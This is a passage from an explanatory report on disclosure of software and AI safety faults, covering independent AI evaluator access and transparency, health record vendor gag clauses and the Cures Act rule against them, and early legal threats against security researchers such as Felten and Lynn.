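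*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that withholding evidence matters a great deal even when the conclusions are published, because nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether humans could lose control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She wants outside scientists to be able to form their own views instead of trusting an evaluator's judgement, and other companies to learn which safety methods work. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. Few readers could interpret the Anthropic report that well.

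An earlier case supports her argument. Anthropic claimed that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. A reader who knows this will probably be less confident in the claim than one who hears only the verdict.

### How independent are the evaluators?

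Critics of OpenAI's programme worry more about access than redaction. Evaluators who cannot talk freely to staff may never learn which questions to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

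Even Apollo, which can interview some employees, must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. The rule helps OpenAI protect unrelated secrets, but an employee who wants to warn Apollo about a flaw may have to tell OpenAI first. After Tomek Korbak's dismissal, some employees may not take that risk. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

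METR's position at Anthropic raises different doubts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote in September, and METR has since contradicted Anthropic over the warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can be critical. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, unless evaluators had a legal right of access, which some current proposals would create.

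The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, has tried to establish a minimum with AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should help readers compare evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. But Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the lab wrote to meet this requirement, makes an exception for binding nondisclosure agreements, so a strict contract overrides the lab's usual practice.

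### What can a business customer say?

A hospital buys an AI system to treat patients, so its lawyers may not think to ask for a right to publish. Commercial contracts commonly treat information as confidential if the seller marks it confidential or if a reasonable person would understand it to be. The seller's list of known errors would probably qualify, and its replies to the hospital's complaints might too.

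If a pharmacist sees the system recommend three times the correct dose, the hospital can argue that this is its own observation and not the seller's secret. That argument is much weaker if the contract lists "performance data" or "test results" as confidential. A seller might want such a clause because a customer who set the system up badly could publish misleading results. The case for secrecy is stronger when the system is a preview, an unfinished version offered for trial, because the seller may correct its faults before release. But if the hospital uses the preview to treat patients, other hospitals doing the same need the warning immediately.

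It is hard to say how common clauses restricting publication are. Companies often publish their standard business terms, but large customers can negotiate their own, and those contracts mostly remain private. A pharmacist who uses an AI tool at work, for example, may not have seen the contract that covers it. Freedom-of-information requests make government contracts somewhat easier to obtain, although US agencies can withhold confidential commercial information.

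A hospital must meet its legal duties regardless of what its contracts say. In the United States, for example, hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths that a medical device may have caused. That duty would not usually cover a general-purpose chatbot, or a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time. The hospital could warn other hospitals about such a near miss only if its contract allowed it to, as was the case when hospitals found faults in electronic health records.

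## How did health record vendors suppress reports of software faults?

For years, US hospitals commonly bought electronic health record software under contracts that could stop them from telling outsiders about its faults. Some of these faults led to wrong doses for children. Hospital staff use the software to keep patients' medical histories, write notes, prescribe drugs, order tests and read the results. Many systems also check orders as doctors enter them, for example by warning that two drugs interact.

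### Why hospitals depended on their vendors

In 2009 Congress created payments for hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic records. The payments went only to those using products certified as meeting federal requirements, as Apathy, Howe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US*. By 2018 more than 94% of US hospitals had a certified system, according to *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (Khairat, Coleman and colleagues, 2018).

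The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), a report requested by a federal agency, cites strong evidence that computerised prescribing can reduce medication errors. But a hospital that discovered a dangerous fault in its software could not easily change vendors. It had spent heavily on adapting the product to its wards, and often only the vendor could maintain it, so the hospital kept paying for service whether or not the vendor fixed the fault. It also had no way of knowing that a rival product would be safer. Other hospitals' experience was therefore most useful before the purchase, but the contracts made it hard to obtain.

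### What the contracts covered

Confidentiality terms could cover almost everything a user saw. Los Angeles County's health department had a contract with the vendor Cerner worth up to $370 million. The contract defined confidential information to include "displays and manuals" as well as source code and prices, and the county needed Cerner's written consent to disclose any of it. Two malpractice lawyers who represent injured patients describe the contract in a column for Law Bulletin Publishing Company (2016).

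Vendors also claimed screenshots as their intellectual property and said that publishing them would help competitors copy their designs. This mattered because many of the faults were visual. For example, a doctor using a drop-down list might click on penicillamine instead of penicillin, a different drug listed next to it. Other hospitals could check for the same problem much more quickly from a screenshot than from a written description. Some vendors kept even their rules on screenshots secret. A senior doctor at one medical centre told Khairat and colleagues that the vendor had a document setting out the limits, but added, "I'm not allowed to share the document".

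Customers who signed "hold harmless" clauses agreed not to hold the vendor responsible for harm that its software caused. Ross Koppel, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Kreda, a software designer, criticised these clauses in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2009. According to Penn Medicine's summary of their article, vendors relied on the legal doctrine of the "learned intermediary". It presumes that doctors, nurses and pharmacists can recognise and correct the software's medical mistakes, so they are responsible if they fail to. Koppel and Kreda replied that clinicians cannot foresee some errors. In one case, a trauma team noticed that software had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been liable for any resulting injuries.

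### How the clauses worked together

Koppel and Kreda also described software that confused pounds with kilograms when calculating doses by weight. Suppose a hospital finds this fault after a toddler weighing 12 kilograms, or about 26 pounds, receives a dose meant for a 26-kilogram child. Under the hold-harmless clause, the hospital is liable for the injury. The vendor has less reason to fix the fault quickly, since it will not pay for the next injury either.

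The hospital would like to warn others, but its lawyers worry that the vendor could sue over the screenshot. A public warning would also prove that the hospital knew of the fault, which could help the family of any child injured before the repair in a lawsuit. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought users might stay silent for both reasons. Other hospitals with the same software don't know about the fault, yet their contracts make their nurses responsible for catching it.

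Vendors had some reasonable grounds for these terms. Hospitals customised the software heavily, so they could have caused a fault themselves, and Koppel and Kreda agreed that vendors should not be liable when customers misused a product. Gary Sastow, a lawyer quoted by Relias Media, traces the gag clauses to a time when many doctors opposed electronic records altogether, and vendors feared that these doctors would criticise a particular product because they disliked the whole idea. Sastow thought this reason no longer applied once doctors accepted the technology, but the clauses had become standard by then.

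Hospitals could also bargain. A contributor to The Health Care Blog argued in 2010 that a vendor's first contract was open to negotiation. Large hospital groups had more bargaining power than small practices. The Institute of Medicine's committee heard that vendors often placed the restrictions in boilerplate contract text, and that customers without a thorough legal review might sign without noticing them.

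### POLITICO's review of 11 contracts

For several years critics had little proof of what the contracts contained, because the contracts were usually confidential. In 2015 the news organisation POLITICO used public records requests to obtain 11 of them from hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida. The sellers were Epic, Cerner, Siemens, Allscripts, eClinicalWorks and Meditech, six of the largest vendors. Ten of the 11 had clauses that could keep customers from disclosing large amounts of information about the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals ‘gag clauses’ built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts*.

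Eleven contracts are too few to show how common the clauses were nationally, and public records requests mostly reach public institutions. But such clauses appeared in contracts with all six vendors, which suggests they were normal in the industry.

The vendors told POLITICO that they rarely invoked the restrictions, which were aimed only at breaches of intellectual property. Some lawyers also thought POLITICO had exaggerated. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) drew on conversations with attorneys who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts and had never seen one that specifically banned disparagement. According to the article, doctors were free to complain about the software unless their complaints broke the confidentiality or intellectual property terms.

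According to Healthcare Dive, David Classen, who helped write the Institute of Medicine's report, blamed the same terms and told POLITICO that insiders considered them the biggest barriers to reporting harmful events. Both sides agreed on how the contracts worked and disagreed mainly about how much the restriction mattered. A doctor could tell a newspaper that the prescribing screen was terrible, but showing the screen to prove it might breach the contract.

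### Did staff stay silent?

Sastow believed that vendors could enforce the clauses but knew of no lawsuit in which a vendor had done so. This supports the vendors' statement that they rarely invoked the clauses, but if the clauses strongly deterred people from reporting faults, there would also have been few breaches to sue over.

Clinicians supplied screenshots for a study of how eight health record systems graphed test results, on condition that nobody could tell which system each came from. None of the eight met all the researchers' criteria for a clear graph, and some of the flaws could have seriously affected patients' safety. The study's lead author told POLITICO that hospital employees "fear for their jobs" if they broke the policy against sharing screens. Hospitals had agreed to the vendors' terms and then imposed them on staff. A researcher at the University of Texas asked Epic's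 chief executive in person for permission to print screenshots in a master's thesis, and was refused.

An earlier study shows more clearly what buyers lost. It found 466 errors in 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions. The error rate ranged from 5.1% with the best system to 37.5% with the worst, but the Institute of Medicine's committee reported that the researchers did not have permission to say which system had which rate. They could only advise hospitals to choose their vendors carefully. The committee did not say who had refused permission, so it is unclear whether a vendor's contract was the cause.

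The only survey figures come from Khairat and colleagues, who questioned members of the American Medical Informatics Association, a society for specialists in health data and software. Of the 126 people whose answers they used, 63% said they could not publish screenshots of their record system with the results of usability tests, 21% said they could publish freely, 7% said they needed permission and 9% did not know. The researchers invited about 3,000 people through discussion groups, which they chose partly because members talked about problems with record systems. People with a grievance were therefore probably more likely to answer.

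Vendors' contracts also do not explain all of the restrictions in the survey. Roughly half of the respondents whose hospitals used open-source software or had written their own faced similar limits, although these hospitals had no commercial vendor. Some hospitals evidently preferred to keep faults in their software private.

### How much harm did the faults cause?

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded in 2011 that health record software had harmed patients, but found little published evidence of how often. It considered the contractual restrictions a significant reason for the lack of evidence, though it acknowledged that it knew very little about how common they were or what effect they had. The committee also noted that most harmful events in medicine go unreported, even in hospitals that still use paper records and encourage staff to report problems, so many software faults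 would have stayed hidden even without gag clauses.

Raj Ratwani and colleagues published better figures in November 2018, in a study of children's care in the journal *Health Affairs*. They reviewed 9,000 safety reports that staff at three health systems had filed between 2012 and 2017, choosing reports likely to involve both medication and the record software. MedStar Health (2018), where Ratwani works, says that the design or use of the software contributed to a medication error in 3,243 cases (36%), and that staff caught most of these errors but 609 reached the patient. According to the journal AJMC, 129 of those 609 errors caused minor or major harm, and none of the reports recorded a death.

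Wrong doses made up 2,740 of the 3,243 errors and 396 of the 609 that reached a child, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Health Record Usability Challenges Contribute to Medication Errors in Children* (2019) shows. The most common fault was poor system feedback, such as no alert when a doctor ordered an unusually large dose. Ratwani told AJMC that systems had failed to flag doses five or ten times too high for a child.

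The researchers selected reports likely to involve the software, so the 36% is not the software's share of all medication errors. The study also does not give a rate of injury per child treated. Two of the three sites used Epic and one used Cerner, but Ratwani warned against simply blaming the vendor, because hospitals sometimes undid safety features when they customised the product.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of gag clauses, because its data came from hospitals' internal reports, which the contracts did not forbid. To measure the harm that the clauses added, researchers would need to count the injuries that happened after another hospital had found the same fault and kept quiet about it, and nobody has published such a count.

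The nearest thing to a test comes from two children's intensive care units that installed the same ordering system. In Pittsburgh, deaths rose significantly after the change. Before Seattle installed the system, its researchers visited Pittsburgh and asked the staff what had gone wrong. They learned, for instance, that Pittsburgh had no ready-made sets of orders for critically ill patients and that doctors could not enter orders until an ambulance had arrived. Seattle prepared its order sets in advance and had no significant rise in deaths. Seattle also involved its intensive care staff in designing the system, so the difference cannot be credited to the visit alone. But the Institute of Medicine's committee pointed out that few hospitals can spend months learning from another, and most would need to read about the problems instead.

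### The eClinicalWorks settlement

In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The government alleged that the company had cheated to get its software certified. The company had allegedly passed a test of whether the software could look up any drug code by typing into the software only the 16 codes that the test required. The software also did not reliably check for dangerous drug interactions in some situations, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

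No court ruled on these allegations. The case was about false claims for government money, so the government did not have to prove that any patient was harmed. The case shows that a vendor could be accused of hiding serious defects from the official testers, which made candid reports from customers more important.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, exposed the alleged fraud. He sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens do this and keep part of the money recovered, and received about $30 million. Few people who notice a faulty dose calculation could do the same, because they would also need evidence of fraud against the government.

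As part of the settlement, eClinicalWorks had to warn customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of them. It also had to let customers discuss the software's problems in any forum, according to Health Data Management's *OIG puts EHR vendors on notice in wake of eClinicalWorks settlement*. A year later the company paid a $132,500 penalty for reporting safety issues to the government late (HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with eClinicalWorks, LLC*). Losing the power to silence customers does not seem to have hurt its sales much, since in July 2017 it announced its best sales month of the year.

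### Who campaigned against the clauses

Clinicians and researchers began the campaign. Koppel and Kreda wanted medical associations to reject blanket hold-harmless clauses. They also wanted the bodies that inspect hospitals to gain more say over contract terms. In late 2010 the American Medical Informatics Association published a position paper that called hold-harmless clauses unethical (Aller and Weiner, in *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts*). Koppel co-wrote it with employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens, among others (Goodman, Berner and colleagues, in *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*), so some people inside the industry shared the objection.

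The Institute of Medicine's committee then asked the health secretary to ensure, as far as possible, that vendors let customers share safety information, including screenshots. It suggested publishing a list of vendors whose contracts allowed this, so buyers could favour them. But the committee recognised that the secretary could not dictate private contract terms without action by Congress or new regulations. When POLITICO published its review four years later, officials at the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal agency that oversees record systems, still said they opposed the clauses but had no power to police them.

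The review attracted attention in Congress, where an aide to Lamar Alexander, the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, said the committee would examine the issue. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave the agency a basis for acting. Before the rules were written, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, publicly joined the criticism of gag clauses. *Improving Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Requires Transparency*, published in *JAMA* in November 2018 and written by people at the association, MedStar Health and Brigham and Women's Hospital, argued that these clauses kept doctors from openly discussing how safe and usable their systems were.

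The agency proposed a ban in early 2019, ten years after Koppel and Kreda's article. It still did not know how many contracts contained gag clauses, and its chief clinical officer, Andrew Gettinger, told WBUR (2019) that it was asking the public for help finding out.

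## How did US law end health record gag clauses, and did reporting increase?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 targeted gag clauses in health record contracts indirectly, by making free discussion of the software a condition of the federal certification that vendors need to sell it. Since 2020, vendors of certified systems have had to let users publish most of what they see on the screen, including wrong doses. It is much less clear whether users report more faults as a result. A 2023 study of journal articles found no increase in published screenshots, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

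### How certification gave the government leverage

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) describes its certification programme as voluntary in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). But vendors can hardly do without certification, because the federal payments for adopting electronic records went only to buyers of certified products.

The Cures Act became law in December 2016 (Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau and colleagues, 2022, *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*). ONC published the detailed rule in May 2020. The act gave ONC power over contracts, which it had lacked, by making vendors drop their gag clauses to keep their certification.

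Vendors must attest that they comply. ONC can review suspected breaches and require the vendor to correct them, according to its *Attestations Fact Sheet* (2022). For a serious violation, federal regulations (eCFR) allow ONC to suspend or terminate a product's certification or ban the vendor from the certification programme. A vendor that lost its certification could lose most of its customers, but those customers would also suffer, so ONC might hesitate to withdraw certification over one contract clause. The rule gives a silenced doctor no right to claim damages, which leaves enforcement to ONC.

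### What vendors can no longer restrict

The rule, which appears in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, protects communication about six subjects:

- the usability of the software
- its interoperability, meaning how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- relevant information about users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging electronic health information
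- the way a user has used the software.

Most complaints about a dangerous fault would fit at least one of these subjects. The software's price is not on the list, so vendors can probably still use contracts to keep it secret. The protection covers every form of communication, including screenshots and video (ONC, 2022).

Vendors may not restrict some reports at all. These include disclosures that the law requires, and reports to government agencies about cybersecurity threats, information blocking or other unlawful practices. Anyone may also tell ONC, or the bodies that certify products for it, that a vendor has broken the certification rules. The same protection covers reports of harmful events, hazards and unsafe conditions to government agencies, hospital accreditors and patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports of medical errors.

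These reports may include the vendor's confidential information and intellectual property. The rule protects "any person or entity", including the vendor's own employees. An engineer at a health record company can therefore report a dosing hazard to a government agency without showing that the hazard is illegal or could cause a catastrophe. Safety staff at an AI company often have to show one or the other under California's SB 53. However, SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation, which the health record rule does not.

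### What vendors may still restrict

A vendor can restrict a report to a journalist, a medical journal or another hospital in only five ways.

| What the vendor may restrict | Limits on the restriction |
|---|---|
| Communications by its own employees and contractors | A hospital that develops its own certified software may not silence staff who use it |
| Information about parts of the software that users do not see | None stated |
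| Use or disclosure of intellectual property in the software | No broader than necessary; may not block a public display that would be fair use |
| Screenshots and video | The vendor may forbid changes other than notes and resizing, and more images than the point needs; it may limit video to things that still images cannot show |
| Information learned solely from testing before release | The restriction ends once the vendor releases the software, except where another row applies |

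To restrict a disclosure, a vendor must now show that the disclosure falls into one of the five categories, not just that the information is confidential.

It is unclear whether the testing exception applies when a hospital uses an unfinished version of the software to treat patients. The vendor could argue that the software was still in testing, and the hospital could reply that it was already in use. In either case, staff could report a hazard to the authorities.

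### Publishing a screenshot of a wrong dose

Suppose a certified health record system reads pounds as kilograms. A doctor orders a fever medicine at 15 milligrams per kilogram for a toddler who weighs 26 pounds, or about 12 kilograms. The software calculates a dose of 390 milligrams instead of about 180. A pharmacist catches the error and wants to warn other hospitals.

The pharmacist can report the hazard to a patient safety organisation and attach anything that helps explain it, including the vendor's confidential technical documents. The vendor may not restrict this report in any way.

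Publishing the error in a medical journal takes more care. The rule protects the subject because the error concerns the software's usability and a user's experience. The vendor cannot rely on its power over employees or pre-release testing, because the pharmacist does not work for the vendor and the product is already on sale. Two screenshots should be enough, one showing the child's weight with the wrong unit and the other showing the suggested dose. The pharmacist may add an arrow pointing to the unit. The rule doesn't mention blacking out a patient's name, so it would be safest to reproduce the error with an invented patient. If the unit changed by itself while the doctor was typing, the pharmacist could publish a short video, because a still image would not show the change.

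The vendor may own the copyright in the screen design, but it cannot use that copyright to prevent fair use. The pharmacist would have a strong claim that two images in an article about a safety fault are fair use, because they show a small part of the product and cannot replace the software. The vendor could still forbid the pharmacist to publish the error's underlying code, which users do not see.

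Hospitals may be a bigger obstacle to reporting than vendors. The rule applies to developers, so a hospital that bought its software can still forbid its staff to publish screenshots, perhaps for fear of being sued. Only hospitals that develop their own certified software have to let their staff speak. This requirement partly addresses a problem found in the survey by Khairat and colleagues, in which many people at hospitals with home-grown or open-source systems said they could not publish freely.

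### What happened to existing contracts

Vendors may not make, renew or enforce a contract that breaks the rule. A vendor that already had such a contract on 30 June 2020 could leave the text unchanged until the next renewal or amendment, when it had to remove or cancel the clause. Until then, it had to tell the customer in writing every year that it would not enforce the clause. ONC extended some deadlines because of the COVID-19 pandemic (*Certification Companion Guide*, 2020), and the notices began in 2021.

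For example, the health record vendor ModMed lists the six protected subjects in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* and encourages customers to read more about the rule.

This arrangement spared vendors and hospitals from renegotiating every contract at once. But a gag clause could stay in a hospital's files for years after it lost its force. The yearly notice went to the vendor's customer, usually the hospital, and the rule did not require the hospital to tell its pharmacists. Someone who asked to see the contract before publishing a screenshot might find the old prohibition but not the notice that cancelled it.

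### Information blocking is a separate matter

The Cures Act also banned information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. This ban, in part 171 of the same title of the code, protects the sharing of patients' records, not criticism of the software. A vendor that refused to send the toddler's record to another hospital could be information blocking, but if it forbade the pharmacist to publish the screenshot, it would be breaking the communications condition.

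The ban also covers more organisations, including doctors, hospitals and the networks that exchange records, as well as vendors of certified software. *The 21st Century Cures Act*, a study of hospital clinicians' views, explains that since April 2021 providers have had to give patients prompt access to their test results and progress notes.

To keep its certification, a vendor must assure the government that it will not block information (eCFR, *§ 170.402 Assurances*). It also may not stop anyone from reporting information blocking to the government.

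The ban has exceptions. An organisation may withhold records to prevent harm to a patient, to protect privacy or security, or to avoid exposing someone to legal risk over lawful reproductive care. It can refuse a request it cannot feasibly meet or take its system offline for maintenance. It may also set reasonable fees, licensing terms and methods of supplying the data. Another exception covers data supplied through TEFCA, a national framework for exchanging records.

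The Cures Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for vendors and exchange networks. Hospitals and doctors can lose some of their Medicare payments instead. The health department's inspector general has been able to fine vendors since September 2023, but the department had apparently announced no fines by the time it promised tougher enforcement two years later. Vendors found to be blocking information could also lose their certification, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*.

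Regulators have received thousands of complaints about information blocking, though these are not proven violations, as Reynolds (2026) reports in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reports ONC's finding that fewer of the organisations that pass records between providers said they had encountered it, although some companies may still do it often. Neither finding shows whether doctors have become freer to criticise their software.

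### Did more screenshots appear?

Bapna, Miller and Ratwani tested one likely effect of the communications condition, that research articles would include more screenshots after the change. For *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots* (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2023), they searched Medline, a database of biomedical research, for US articles published between January 2015 and April 2023 and kept those about the usability and safety of record systems.

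Two of the researchers independently checked each article for a screenshot of a design or technical problem. If an article had none, they judged whether it described a problem in enough detail that a screenshot would have helped.

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles found | 151 | 70 |
| Relevant articles | 79 | 40 |
| Relevant articles with a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
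| Relevant articles that lacked a screenshot but would have benefited from one | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |

The share of articles with screenshots hardly changed. Many of the articles didn't need one, so it may be fairer to count only those where a screenshot was present or would have helped. Of these, 6 of 14 had one in the earlier period and 3 of 11 in the later period, which also shows no improvement.

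However, these numbers are very small. If the rule had doubled the true share of articles with screenshots to 15%, a sample of 40 articles would still contain three or fewer with screenshots about 13% of the time. The study therefore makes a large increase unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

The timing also makes an effect harder to detect. Bapna and colleagues counted all of 2020 as after the change, although they date the restriction on gag clauses to 30 June of that year. They acknowledge that some articles in the later group may have been submitted to journals while gag clauses were still in effect. Much of the research for those articles was probably done even earlier.

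The apparent rise in articles that lacked a useful screenshot is also hard to interpret. Under the old contracts, some authors may never have considered including screenshots and may have written articles that did not need them. If so, the earlier figure of 10.1% is too low.

A more basic problem is that journal articles are a narrow measure of reporting. A pharmacist who finds a dosing error is more likely to tell a colleague at another hospital, post in a users' forum or file a safety report than to write a paper. The rule could have made all of these more common without increasing the number of screenshots in journals, or it may have changed none of them.

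### Why might people still hold back?

Bapna and colleagues suggest that authors and publishers may be confused about the rule. The American Medical Association addressed this possible confusion in a series on regulatory myths, in which *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* points doctors to ONC's explanation of the communications condition. A doctor who spent a decade under a gag clause has little reason to check whether it still applies, and a journal editor may ask for the vendor's permission out of habit.

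Another explanation is that hospitals fear their vendors, because they still depend on them for repairs and upgrades. The rule forbids any practice that restricts protected communication, which would include an open threat. But if a vendor took longer to answer a hospital's calls after an unwelcome article, the hospital would struggle to prove that the article was the reason.

Some researchers also lack access to the software. In the 2018 survey by Khairat and colleagues, one in five faculty members and researchers had no access to a record system. About 72% could use one for research on usability or other subjects, and half of those could not publish screenshots. The communications condition can help people publish if they already have access, but it doesn't require a vendor or hospital to give anyone access.

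These explanations are plausible, but Bapna and colleagues reviewed articles and did not ask the authors why they had left out screenshots. They recommend that ONC publicise the rule and warn vendors of consequences for blocking screenshots, even implicitly. They also want journal editors to ask for screenshots that would help readers.

Workers criticised their employers more on Glassdoor after three US states restricted nondisclosure agreements, but they could post anonymously and in a few minutes. By contrast, a hospital researcher who reports flaws in a vendor's software publishes under their own name, often needs their employer's approval, and may still depend on that software at work.

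### What changed in 2026

In December 2025, HHS proposed large cuts to its health IT certification requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect in late December.

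The communications condition appears to be unchanged. ONC's final rule covers several other conditions of certification, including those on assurances, real-world testing and attestations, but has no section on communications. The rule may therefore change how vendors confirm that they comply, but not their duty to let users speak.

The cuts could still affect who has that duty. A company whose only product is a small one, certified for a function that ONC no longer certifies, might leave the programme and be free to write gag clauses again. The large record vendors will probably stay because their customers still need certified systems. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* notes that contracts and market demand may still require many of the functions that ONC proposed to stop certifying.

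The original proposal would also have changed the rules on information blocking by removing the TEFCA exception and narrowing the exceptions for infeasible requests and for the manner of supplying data. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains that the agency was concerned that some organisations were citing the manner exception to defend agreements it had never covered. According to AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, the proposed definitions would also have covered automated access to records, for example by autonomous AI systems.

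ONC put off a decision on all of these changes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the delay and said the agency had taken its concerns seriously.

### Does the condition cover medical AI?

Whether the rule covers an AI tool depends mostly on who sells it and whether it is part of a certified product. The rule applies to developers in the certification programme and protects communication about a developer's "health IT". That phrase could include everything the developer sells, but ModMed describes the duty in its notice as covering "our certified HIT". The narrower reading seems more likely, because the duty is a condition of certification.

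| AI tool | Does the communications condition apply? |
|---|---|
| A feature that the vendor builds into its certified record system | Probably |
| A separate, uncertified product from the same vendor | Unclear, but less likely |
| Another company's tool, connected to the record system | Probably to the record vendor's own screens; not to the AI company unless it also has a certified product |
| A general chatbot that a doctor opens in a web browser | No, unless the company has a certified product that includes it |

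Suppose an AI assistant inside the certified record system recommends 390 milligrams for the toddler. The pharmacist can probably publish a screenshot of the recommendation, because users see it. If the assistant gives different answers to the same question, the pharmacist may need many screenshots to show how often it is wrong, and the rule permits as many as are needed. But the vendor can still keep the assistant's training data and hidden instructions secret, because users do not see them.

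If another company makes the assistant, the pharmacist may need to check two contracts. The record vendor may have to allow the screenshot even if the AI company's contract forbids it. ONC could not use certification to pressure an AI company that has no certified products. The record vendor may also protect other companies' intellectual property in its software, but only as far as necessary.

Hospitals will soon have less right to information from vendors about the weaknesses of AI tools. Under earlier rules, vendors that supplied a predictive AI tool as part of a certified system had to provide what ONC calls a "model card". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of what the card covers, such as the tool's intended use and patients, its known risks, the nature of its training data and external checks of its accuracy. The final HTI-5 rule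 drops the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). For example, a vendor that knows its AI assistant makes mistakes with children's weights will no longer have to disclose this on a model card, so other hospitals may first learn of the problem when a pharmacist publishes it.

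## How did security researchers gain legal protection?

Security researchers gained legal protection piecemeal over about twenty years, through company promises, a federal directive, a copyright exemption and a change in prosecution policy, whereas Congress dealt with gag clauses in health record contracts in a single law. Testing software in good faith is probably less risky now than it was in 2001, but much of the protection consists of promises that a company or agency can withdraw. Researchers interviewed as late as January 2026 still described dropping projects and keeping vulnerabilities to themselves.

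### The music industry's letter to Edward Felten

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, invited the public to try to break the technologies it was considering for protecting digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led a team that took part and wrote a paper about the defects it found. Matthew Oppenheim, the initiative's secretary and an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America, tried to stop the paper.

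Participants in the challenge had clicked to accept an agreement that let them attack sample music files. The agreement also waived possible claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the law that contains Section 1201, but only for the challenge itself. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) told Felten that publishing the results would go beyond this permission and expose the team to legal action. He accepted that the researchers had scientific motives but feared that their paper would help people strip one of the technologies, which was already in commercial use, from recordings. He sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel, the chair of the workshop where Felten planned to speak, and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked.

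After the team withdrew the paper, Oppenheim said that the group had never intended to sue (Salon, 2001). Felten and his colleagues asked a court to rule that they had a constitutional right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over a presentation in August 2001, and the government told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying such technologies. The judge dismissed the case in November. In *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), EFF, which had represented the team, quoted Felten as saying that they would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling". Without one, other researchers could cite only the assurances.

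The threat also affected people who had nothing to do with the challenge. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel system for protecting digital video. He would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared a lawsuit or arrest there, according to EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*. Ferguson was supporting Felten's case, so he had a reason to stress the harm. Still, he named a specific finding he was withholding because of Section 1201, which supporters of the AI research exemption could not do in 2024.

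### Cisco and the pages torn from the programme

Internet Security Systems (ISS) paid Michael Lynn to study the software on Cisco's routers, which handled nearly all internet traffic. Lynn discovered how an attacker could take full control of a router. He was due to present the work in July 2005 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

Shortly before the talk, ISS and Cisco withdrew their support to give Cisco more time to deal with the flaws. Cisco sent people to tear about 20 pages out of the printed conference materials. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway.

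Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat for copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005). Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* adds that Cisco considered the information illegally obtained because Lynn had reverse engineered its product. Lynn settled within days, giving up his research materials and agreeing not to discuss the flaws in public. A permanent injunction backed the agreement. Black Hat's organisers spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before the companies dropped the case against them.

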